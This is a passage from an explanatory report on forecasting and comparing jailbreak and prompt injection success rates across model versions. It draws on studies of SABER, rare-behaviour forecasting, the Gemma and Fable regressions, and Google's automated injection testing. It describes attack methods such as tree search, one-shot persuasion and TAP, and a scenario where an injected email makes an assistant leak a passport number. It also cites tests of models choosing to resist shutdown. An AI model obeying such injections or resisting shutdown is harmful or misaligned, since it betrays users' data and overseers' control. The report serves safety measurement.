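Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using three attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1 mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B) and two automated judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request to measure ASR@1,000 reliably. They then tried to predict that figure from a random 100 of those attempts.

SABER's forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. The introduction gives SABER's average error as 1.25, but the 12 errors in the results table average 1.66, matching the abstract. SABER's worst forecast was 82.5%, when the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of its 12 forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. The team acknowledges that SABER tends to underestimate.

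This is strong evidence for a tenfold extrapolation. When the team extrapolated from 50 attempts to 1,000, a factor of 20, the average error was still only 2.3 points. They did not test a hundredfold extrapolation like the one in the worked example. The Beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in only nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, more requests than expected had chances close to 0 or 1.

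Both models were fairly easy to break, with a true ASR@1,000 between 72% and 100%. The team left out the most expensive models because of their cost. A well-defended model would be a harder case for SABER, because if nearly every request fails all 100 times, the test contains few successes from which to estimate α.

The forecasts also predict what a judge will record, which at large *N* can differ greatly from actual harm. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, a request that never succeeds has a 63% chance of at least one recorded success in 1,000 attempts. With the random letter changes against Llama, ASR@1,000 was 97.6% under one judge and 88.0% under the other. SABER predicted both to within about a percentage point, but this accuracy doesn't show which judge was right.

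### Repeated attempts in system cards

Some system cards now give success rates for repeated prompt injection attempts, but developers differ widely in how much they publish. The technology news site VentureBeat compared several companies' documents. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, gave rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and for 1 and 200 attempts in coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, from April, gave a single score against known attacks. Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta's tests did not show the effect of repeated attempts.

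The rates below come from Anthropic's cards, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, in VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, and in The Decoder for the two newest models.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Same | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Same | 100 | 63.0% |
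| Opus 4.6 | Coding, without added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Using a computer through its screen, without added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan indirect prompt injection benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Same | 15 | 2.0% |

Two attack success rates are comparable only if they were measured with the same test, number of attempts and safeguards. The last two rows seem to meet these conditions, and they show the rate falling by nearly two-thirds from one model to the next. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

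The 33.6% for Opus 4.5 and the 2.0% for Opus 5 apparently come from different Gray Swan benchmarks, so the difference between them is not a sound measure of progress. The 33.6% is easier to compare with a figure from Bengio and colleagues, who report that attackers could hijack models released between April 2024 and July 2025 about half the time within ten attempts. That comparison also suggests an improvement, though a smaller one.

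Converting a single-attempt rate such as OpenAI's into a rate for repeated attempts requires further data. A 5% rate could mean that attacks always succeed in one scenario in 20 and never in the rest, in which case ASR@100 is also 5%. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success in every scenario, ASR@100 is 99.4%.

The three figures for Opus 4.5 allow a rough check on the Beta model. If every scenario had the same chance of success, a rate of 4.7% at one attempt would become 38% at ten and 99% at 100. A Beta curve that passes through the published figures for one and ten attempts reaches about 85% at 100. The actual figure was 63%, so success levelled off much sooner than either calculation predicts. A full test of SABER would need the number of successes in each scenario, but this check shows that extending a curve from two published averages can be misleading.

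Perhaps some scenarios were impossible to break with the attacks in the benchmark. Under a Beta distribution every request gives way eventually, so Feng and colleagues also offer a version in which a share π of requests never does:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx (1-\pi)\left(1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}N^{-\alpha}\right)$$

If a tenth of requests are unbreakable, the attack success rate levels off at 90% as attempts increase. The unbreakable fraction is hard to estimate, because after 100 failures an unbreakable request looks the same as one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. The attempts in the benchmark may also not have been independent, for example if attacks that failed once were likely to fail again.

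Small samples are another problem. The two rates for Opus 4.6 at 200 attempts, 78.6% and 57.1%, match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have included as few as 14 scenarios, although a multiple of 14 would also fit. If there were only 14, the safeguards' apparent benefit would be a difference of three scenarios.

### The worst of many different queries

ASR@*N* describes a fixed set of requests, each tried *N* times. A released model also receives a huge number of different queries, many of them only once. For the gravest harms, a developer wants to know whether any of these queries will get a dangerous answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, forecasts this from a small sample of queries.

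The forecasts start from a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly look safe in a test that collects one answer. The probability is still useful because it shows how close the query came to producing the behaviour.

Most of the danger lies with the few queries that have the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score,

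$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

with natural logarithms. The score rises with *p*, from −2.63 when *p* is one in a million to 0.37 when *p* is one half. The reason for using it comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line when ψ is high:

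$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Here *S*(ψ) is that share, and *a* is negative. The team fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score stands for the top 1 in 1,000, the next for the top 2 in 1,000, and so on. To find the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, set *S* to 1/*n* and solve:

$$-\log n = a\psi_n + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

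The paper prints log *n* − *b* in its version of this last step, which does not follow from the line before.

A small example shows both the method and the misprint. Suppose the 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> and the 1-in-1,000 query has one of 10<sup>−4</sup>. Their scores are −2.626 and −2.220, a rise of 0.405 for a tenfold increase in queries. Two more tenfold steps bring the score to −1.409 for the 1-in-100,000 query, and converting back gives

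$$p = e^{-e^{1.409}} \approx 0.017$$

or about 1.7%. Anyone who found that query could expect a dangerous answer after about 60 tries, although no query in a test of 1,000 was likely to have much more than a 1-in-10,000 chance. The formula as printed would give 99.6%. It would also put the 1-in-100 query at 98.6% when its measured value is one in a million, so the sign must be wrong.

The forecast is quite sensitive to the measurements. Doubling the probability for the 1-in-1,000 query from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would raise the forecast from 1.7% to 3.9%, and halving the original probability would lower the forecast to 0.6%.

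The same line can also forecast what the team calls aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers every query once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The probability of at least one failure during deployment can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous. With 100,000 independent queries that each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a failure, it is 86%.

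### How often those forecasts miss

Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they calculated the probability that the model being tested would give one particular harmful sentence. This takes much less compute than sampling answers, because a language model assigns a probability to each word as it writes. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, for two Claude models and the versions of them that had not yet been trained to refuse.

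Forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least three orders of magnitude on average. A developer with a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of these large misses. The team suggests adding uncertainty estimates, which the method doesn't yet provide.

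Forecasts from the straight-line fit were too low 34% of the time, which would have made a developer too confident. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so the straight-line fit is biased towards caution. A rival method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time because ordinary queries determined the shape of the tail.

The forecasts were more accurate in a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the team collected 100 to 500 answers per query and checked them for a key piece of dangerous information. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. When no test query had an elicitation probability above one half but a query in the larger set did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. However, the largest set in this test had 10,000 queries, so the extrapolation was shorter.

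The method also worked without an attacker. The team wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to resist a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose such an option were off by 0.05 on average and were too low about 24% of the time.

None of the experiments extrapolated by much more than three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching billions of queries would require extending the same line only a little further. That seems optimistic, since going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, and the forecast error caused by a slightly wrong slope grows as the line is extended.

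### When the future differs from the test

Both methods assume that later attacks will resemble the test sample. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β are specific to one set of requests and one attack method, and that the forecast may fail if either changes. Jones and colleagues say developers can build their test sets from past use or a small trial release, though they accept that queries may change over time. Their argument is more convincing for ordinary users than for attackers. For example, a forecast could not have accounted for the reusable template in Gray Swan's injection contest if its sample was collected before anyone thought of the template.

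Neither forecast covers attackers who learn from their failures. Each attempt in Feng and colleagues' tests is independent of the ones before it, and Jones and colleagues say that they study attackers who do not adapt. This omission matters for recent models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four families of automated jailbreak on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and found that adaptive attacks accounted for most of what still worked, while disguising the text in fixed ways had almost stopped working.

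A developer could instead search directly for the worst input. Jones and colleagues argue that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss others by looking in the wrong place. They suggest weighing search results together with forecasts from random queries. That seems right, because the forecasts are more informative about accidents and casual misuse, while searches are more informative about a determined attacker.

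Neither forecast allows for operators closing accounts after repeated failures. Suppose an attack works once in 1,000 attempts and the operator closes an account after 20 failures. An attacker with one account then has a 2% chance of success, compared with 63% for someone who can make 1,000 attempts, and would need 50 accounts to make that many. But closing accounts would barely reduce the risk from a million people who each ask once, which is the situation aggregate risk describes.

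An attacker might also avoid notice by mixing attacks with harmless prompts. Feng and colleagues extend their formula to this case by replacing *N* with the expected number of attacks. If one prompt in 100 is an attempt at the same forbidden request, a million prompts include 10,000 attempts. The attacker has to send more prompts this way, but each attempt is no less likely to work.

Finally, a forecast applies to one version of a model, and new versions come out often. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 is dated 24 July 2026, and its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) followed on 9 November, so three releases fell within 108 days.

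Jones and colleagues propose forecasting from live traffic to address several of these problems. An operator would keep measuring the elicitation probabilities of real queries, refit the line as new queries arrived, and estimate how much longer the system could run at low risk. In the example above, a query with a 1% chance of a dangerous answer should appear after about 51,000 queries. A service that receives 10,000 relevant queries a day would have about five days to act.

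Live data would make the sample more realistic, and Feng and colleagues' results suggest that forecasts can still be fairly accurate when some requests have more attempts than others. In one test, they gave each request a different number of attempts, averaging 50, to imitate the records of an online service. Their forecasts of ASR@200 for GPT-4.1 mini were off by 0.3 to 5.8 percentage points.

The amount of sampling required is a bigger obstacle, because measuring a probability accurately can take hundreds of answers to a single query. Jones and colleagues point out that only the ten highest probabilities matter, so an operator could stop sampling early on queries that look safe. They did not try live forecasting, which would give little warning of a new kind of attack that worked on first use. The operator would also have to recheck the fit after every change to the system.

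## What changes when a model is updated

Operators want to know how far an ASR measured on one version of a model applies to the next, but few researchers have tested successive versions with the same attacks. Three studies from 2026 did, and each found at least one newer model that was easier to attack than its predecessor. However, each comparison has a weakness that makes the size of the change uncertain.

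### Three Anthropic models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, originally covered Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A revised version adds Fable 5.1, a minor update of Fable 5. The test set contains 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Another language model, with its refusals removed, wrote the attacks.

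The study ran only two kinds of attack in full against all three models. In tree search, the attacker model writes several versions of a request, drops the weakest and rewrites the others based on the target's answers, for up to three rounds. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker model rewrites the request once to make it sound justified. The study counts each method applied to each request as one attempt, which gives 15,652 attempts per model.

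| Share of attempts that succeeded | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search, leaving out empty replies | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| One-shot persuasion, leaving out empty replies | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The overall attack success rate halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled with the update to Fable 5.1. About two-thirds of the extra successes came from persuasion. The success rate of persuasion rose from 0.5% to 15.7% on requests about fraud and other crime, and from 0.6% to 11.3% on a category that includes insults and hate speech.

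The same update made the model safer on child-safety requests, where the tree search succeeded 10.2% of the time against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 did worse than both, at 18.6%. It also did worse on cybersecurity requests, at 11.4%, compared with 0.6% for Fable 5 and 1.1% for Fable 5.1. A company running a coding assistant might therefore be better off with Fable 5.1 than with Opus 4.8, even though the tree search succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 overall.

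Part of the change comes from how often the models replied. Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of the attempts, Fable 5.1 to 24% and Opus 4.8 to 9%. Among attempts that got a reply, the tree-search success rates are fairly close, so Fable 5's advantage against that attack came largely from not answering. An empty reply is still a failed attack, so an attacker would have succeeded 5.02% of the time. But a developer who makes a model less evasive to please its users may lose that protection without noticing. The rise in persuasion attacks' success rate, by contrast, remains when empty replies are excluded.

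A scoring program flagged possible successes during the attack. Five judge models then read the flagged answers, and an attempt counted as successful only if at least four rated the answer harmful. The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the flagged attempts and the most lenient 66.5%. In the matched tests, the four-of-five rule rejected about a third of the answers that at least one judge had rated harmful. The share was 45% for Opus 4.8, 39% for Fable 5 and 17% for Fable 5.1. These shares exclude the answers that no judge rated harmful, so the panel rejected more than a third of the flagged answers.

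Fable 5 had the lowest rate however many votes the institute required to confirm a success. Opus 4.8 had the highest rate when one or two votes were enough, and Fable 5.1 had the highest when three or more were required. The original version of the study used three judges and a simple majority, but one of the three confirmed nearly everything. Moving to the stricter panel cut confirmed successes against Opus 4.8, across all attack methods, from 1,620 to 1,315. Comparing one model's old figure with another's new figure would therefore include a difference caused by the change in judges.

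### The attacker changed as well

The institute used a version of Qwen3-32B to attack Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but a version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B to attack Fable 5.1. The tripling therefore comes from comparing two pairs that differ in both attacker and target. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mismatch to comparing one medical treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

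The study gives three reasons to think the change of attacker does not explain all the differences in the results. A stronger attacker should raise all the rates by a similar factor, but the rate for persuasion rose 18-fold while the rate for the tree search rose by less than a factor of two. A stronger attacker also should not make a model look safer, yet the updated model looked safer on child safety. Finally, the two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family.

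None of these is decisive. Tree search gives a mediocre attacker several chances to recover from a poor first try, while one-shot persuasion gives it none, so the attacker's writing skill could easily matter more for persuasion. The fall on child safety is also hard to interpret, because the attacker model did the initial scoring in the tree search against Fable 5.1 but not in the other runs. According to the study's limitations section, the tree-search gap between the two Fable models vanishes once empty replies are left out, but the study's own results give 9.74% and 12.07%.

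An attacker model's size is a poor guide to its strength. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) tested eight attacker models on the same two targets. Success against Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 1.67% to 13.00% depending on the attacker, and the best attacker, Phi-3.5-mini, was the smallest. These attacks targeted the faithfulness of answers, so the rates may not apply to forbidden requests. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) models jailbreak success as a function of the gap between the attacker's and the target's scores on a general test of ability. If that is right, a newer and more capable attacker would have raised the success rates against Fable 5.1 even if Fable 5.1 had not changed.

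Still, swapping attackers in the eight-model test changed the results by at most a factor of about eight, well short of 18. So the update probably did make Fable 5.1 easier to persuade, but how much easier is unknown. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would resolve most of that uncertainty, but the institute has not done this.

### Four generations of Gemma

Mitra (2026), in *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, ran the same attack program against four generations of Gemma, Google's family of models with downloadable weights. The program starts from 400 harmful requests and sorts its attacks into a grid by strategy, disguise and type of harm. It keeps the best attack in each cell, then alters and combines these over 200 rounds of 50 attempts each. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks left in the grid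 at the end that succeed, so it describes a selected set rather than the average attempt.

Mitra revised the study in November 2026 to count only answers with harmful content as successes. The first version had counted every answer that wasn't a refusal.

| Model | Parameters | ASR in the first version | ASR in the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 59.4% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 45.5% | 19.0% |
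| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 68.7% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 33.9% | 12.3% |

The order of the four models is the same under both definitions, with Gemma 3 the easiest to attack and Gemma 4 the hardest. Transfer between generations changed the most. The first version reported that about 45% of the attacks from other generations worked on Gemma 3. In the revision, 4.5% to 6.7% did, and the range across all pairs of models was 1.4% to 7.9%. Most of the transferred attacks previously counted as successes had produced answers that weren't harmful.

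The new definition is better suited to measuring risk, but it is harder to apply. When a larger judge model rechecked 52 answers for the first version, its refusal labels matched the original judge's 96% of the time, but its harmfulness labels matched only slightly more often than expected by chance.

The program ran three times against each model, with different random choices each time. In the first version, Mitra reported the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 as statistically significant, with a *p*-value of 0.030. A *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two models were really equally easy to attack. The revision withdraws the claim, because three runs per model cannot produce a value that low in a standard test that makes no assumption about the shape of the data. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three:

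$$\binom{6}{3}=20 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p_{\min}=\frac{2}{20}=0.10$$

If the models were equal, all 20 ways of dividing the six results between them would be equally likely. Two of these put every result from one model above every result from the other, so even the clearest possible difference would arise by chance 10% of the time. A fourth run for each model would have lowered this minimum to 2 in 70, or about 3%. The two extra runs would have taken only about eight hours of computing.

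Three runs can still support a conclusion about direction, since Gemma 3 had a higher rate than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run. The size of the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 is quite uncertain because Gemma 2's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points around an average of 19.0%. More runs would not reveal the cause of the rise, because the two models differed in several ways. Gemma 3 was larger and was the first in the family to accept images, and Google may also have changed the safety training.

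### Why old attacks can miss a regression

Replaying the attacks that worked on a model's old version can make the new version look safer even if it is weaker overall. Every saved attack succeeded against the old version, so their success rate on the new version can only stay the same or fall.

The Gemma results show how misleading it can be to replay old attacks on an updated model. Attacks developed on Gemma 2 succeeded 19.0% of the time on that model and at most 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3. A tester who replayed them would have reported that the success rate fell by about two-thirds or more. But fresh attacks on Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time, so the success rate actually rose.

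*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes the same problem in image classifiers. An updated classifier may resist more adversarial examples on average but be fooled by some that the old one resisted, which the paper calls negative flips. Suppose the old version resists 900 of 1,000 attacks and the new one resists 930, but 20 of the attacks that succeed against the new version failed against the old one. The average improves by three percentage points, but a tester who had saved only the 100 attacks that succeeded against the old version would miss all 20 negative flips. Saving the failed attacks too takes almost no extra effort and makes such flips detectable.

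Testers need new attacks to find weaknesses that the old attacks miss. They have to attack each version with the same attacker and the same effort, and can then try the new attacks on the old version to see whether it already had the weakness.

Replaying saved attacks tests only whether someone who copies a published attack will succeed, but that is worth knowing because most attacks seen outside the laboratory have been copied or crude. Huang and colleagues ran 11 published jailbreak methods against 12 Llama and GPT models and found that newer models generally resisted them better. This is real progress against known methods, though developers had time to train against some of them.

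Skipping versions can also hide a regression. A comparison of Gemma 1 with Gemma 4 would show the rate falling from 21.3% to 12.3% but miss the regression in Gemma 3. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found the same pattern in a different kind of test, which looked for security flaws in code that models write. In three Chinese model families, the gap between code that worked and code that was also secure widened in the middle version and had narrowed again by the newest.

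### The same 726 prompts, a generation later

A fixed set of prompts can reveal that a model became less safe after an update, provided the prompts weren't chosen because they had worked before. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 prompts to four models that accept images as well as text, and later to their four successors. Professional red-teamers wrote the prompts, half of which included an image. People rated every answer for harm on a five-point scale, producing 82,256 ratings.

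| Older and newer model | ASR, older | ASR, newer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

Most of the prompts had failed against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, so the success rate had plenty of room to rise. The GPT figures also combine a rise from 9% to 27% for prompts with an image and a fall from 30% to 26% for prompts with text alone. Like Fable 5.1, both newer models with higher success rates refused less often than their predecessors.

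The rates for the older GPT and Claude models are uncertain because the paper reports them inconsistently. The table uses the appendix figures, but those in the main text are much lower. For example, GPT-4o's rate on text-only prompts is 30% in the appendix and 4.3% in the main text. The reported changes between generations match the appendix. If the main text were correct, the two increases would be even larger.

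The raters also changed, from a group of 17 for the older models to a group of 12 for the newer ones. A stricter second group would make every newer model look worse, but it would not explain why two families got worse while two improved. So the difference between families, at least, probably comes from the models. Ford and colleagues allow for differences between raters in their statistical analysis, and the margin of error is about four times as wide for comparisons with the newer models as for comparisons among the older ones.

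The Gemma study offers some support for using fixed prompts. In the study's first version, the 400 plain requests showed the same rise at Gemma 3 without the attack program. That result used the old definition of success, so it shows only that Gemma 3 refused less often.

### When an update helps the defender

A change to a model can also spoil an attacker's preparations. Some companies often retrain the network intrusion detectors they use to pick out malicious traffic, because normal traffic changes. Each retraining makes the attacker's knowledge of the detector out of date.

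*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) tests how much retraining matters, using three detectors retrained daily on a mixture of old and new traffic. The attacker had full knowledge of each detector as it was on the first day, and used it to work out small changes that would make the detector misclassify traffic. The experimenters then applied attacks based on this knowledge to the original detector and to the same detector after one and two retrainings. The retraining data contained no attacks of this kind.

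The table shows the share of malicious traffic that each detector missed under one of the three attack methods they tried.

| Detector | No attack | Attack on the same day | After one retraining | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 0% | 49.9% | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| Support vector machine | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional neural network | 0% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 1.8% |

One retraining removed most of the attack's effect. The convolutional network's main problem was the many false alarms it raised because the experimenters had also altered harmless traffic. Most of these also disappeared after one retraining.

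This is early evidence from a draft circulated for comment. It covers only three days of a single dataset from 2018. The attacker altered the numbers that the detector calculates from the traffic, which is easier than altering the traffic itself. More importantly, the attacker never rebuilt the attack. An attacker who could rebuild it every day would always be in the position this one was in on the first day. elShehaby and Matrawy also expect retraining to do little against attackers who add random changes without studying the detector, since those attacks don't depend on its details.

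It is unclear how far this applies to language models. The low transfer between Gemma generations suggests that a large update can disable many old attacks. But those generations are different models of different sizes, and a minor release may leave most attacks working. An attacker with an automated search can also develop new attacks quickly. In tests of the Anthropic models, most successful tree searches needed only one or two rounds.

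### How many attempts a comparison takes

Suppose an operator measures an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% for one version of a model and 4% for the next. With a hundred attempts on each, these rates mean two successes and four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before testing, the operator can calculate how many attempts are needed to reliably detect an increase of this size.

The usual standard has two parts. A significance level of 5% means that if the versions are equally easy to attack, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if the difference is real, the test will detect it 80% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of questions this requires. For independent attempts that either succeed or fail, with true rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, it reduces to

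$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

attempts on each version. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. For 2% and 4%,

$$n\approx 7.85\times\frac{0.0196+0.0384}{0.02^2}\approx 1{,}140$$

| True rates in the two versions | Attempts needed on each version |
|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 |
| 0.5% and 1% | about 4,670 |
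| 0.05% and 0.1% | about 47,000 |

The middle row is a calculation from Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. When rates are low, the number of attempts needed to detect a doubling is roughly 23.5 divided by the lower rate. A rate ten times lower therefore requires ten times as many attempts, so regressions become harder to detect as defences improve.

Kaur checked eight public sets of safety tests and found that none would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a drop in a model's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, would detect it about 23% of the time. A developer who runs 520 prompts on two versions and finds "no significant difference" has therefore learned very little about changes of that size.

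Ruling out a high attack success rate in one version takes far fewer attempts than detecting a small change between two versions. If about 300 attempts all fail, the upper 95% bound on the rate is 1%. Telling a rate of 1% from 0.5% takes more than 15 times as many attempts on each version.

The change of attacker is a bigger problem than sampling error in the comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. By the same formula, about 270 independent attempts per version would be enough to detect a difference between 2.72% and 8.19%, and the institute made 15,652. Rerunning a few hundred of the requests against Fable 5 with the newer attacker would have been far more useful than adding new ones.

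### Repeated attempts on the same task

The formula counts independent attempts, but attempts on the same task usually aren't independent. An agent that has fallen for one planted instruction in a simulated inbox is more likely to fall for the next one in the same inbox, so the second attempt adds less information than an attempt on a new task would.

Statisticians correct for this with a design effect. If each task receives *m* attempts, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts on the same task, then

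$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If a test makes 100 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, and outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, the 4,000 attempts are equivalent to about 370 independent ones. That is far short of the 1,140 needed to tell 2% from 4%. With a correlation of 1, every attempt on a scenario has the same outcome, and the 4,000 are equivalent to 40. More attempts per scenario hardly help. At a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 400 independent attempts.

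Correlations like this occur in ordinary tests. Miller analysed results from Anthropic models on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the margin of error, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. Jailbreak prompts written from a few templates probably have the same problem.

Adaptive attacks are an extreme case, since each attempt depends on how the last one went. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each to the reply, has carried out one trial. For a second trial, the tester has to start again with a different person or a fresh run of the attack program. Testing whole campaigns takes fewer trials than testing single messages, because campaigns succeed much more often and differences between high success rates are easier to detect. Telling a 40% success rate from a 60% one takes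 about 94 campaigns on each version of the model.

Testing both versions on the same tasks recovers some of the lost precision. A task that is hard in one version is usually hard in the other, so comparing the versions task by task removes much of the variation between tasks. In one of Miller's examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the number of questions needed by a third.

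Many testers seem to skip these corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. With errors that small, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time would raise one 24% to 43% of the time. The paper is about changes in models' general tendencies, but it includes a check that would work just as well for attacks. The check compares two sets of answers from the same version of a model, so any difference must be noise. If repeated comparisons show a "regression" much more than 5% of the time, the tester needs wider error bars before comparing different versions.

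## Automated attack testing between releases

People who attack AI systems by hand can spend weeks on one version of a product, which may have changed by the time they finish. Large developers have therefore built programs that write, test and improve attacks, and that can run again after each change. Google and OpenAI have explained how their programs find attacks but have said little about which results would stop a release.

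### Google's email-theft test

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a scenario in which an attacker tries to steal a user's passport number through an AI assistant that can read and send email. The user mentions the number in conversation and later asks the assistant to summarise the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the number to the attacker, and fails if it only summarises the email.

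The attacker doesn't know what the user said earlier, so one email has to work in many different conversations. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind builds this requirement into its tests. For each scenario, the team wrote 2,000 conversations with different private details, developed injections on some of them and measured success on 500 others. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of those 500 conversations in which the best injection stole the data.

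Three automated methods write the injections. In Actor Critic, one model proposes an injection, the target returns the probability that it would obey, and a second model suggests improvements. Beam Search starts with a blunt request and adds random text fragments to the end, keeping those that raise that probability. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) uses only the target's written responses. It measures how far each one is from the desired action and builds on the closest attempts.

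In every scenario, at least one method stole the data in over 70% of conversations with Gemini 2.0 when it had no defences. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to produce. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks and tested it on 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate of these injections fell from 92% to 18%, but new attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded much more often.

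| Scenario | Attack method | ASR, Gemini 2.0 | ASR, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall was 47 percentage points, but an attacker would use the best method. TAP still worked almost every time on the calendar tool, which Google had left out of the attack training. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had relied on the replayed attacks alone.

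Old attacks are still worth replaying. The team also tested eight added defences on Gemini 2.0, using each of the three attack methods. In eight of the 24 combinations of defence and method, injections developed against the undefended model worked better on the defended model than injections developed against it directly. The team suspects that some defences obscure the signal the attack search relies on without making the model much safer.

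### A catalogue of known attacks

Google runs a broader process for Workspace, its suite of office products. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central catalogue of attacks from four sources: human red-teamers, automated red-teaming, outside researchers who report flaws for a reward, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates an earlier one, classify its technique and effect, and assign it to a team.

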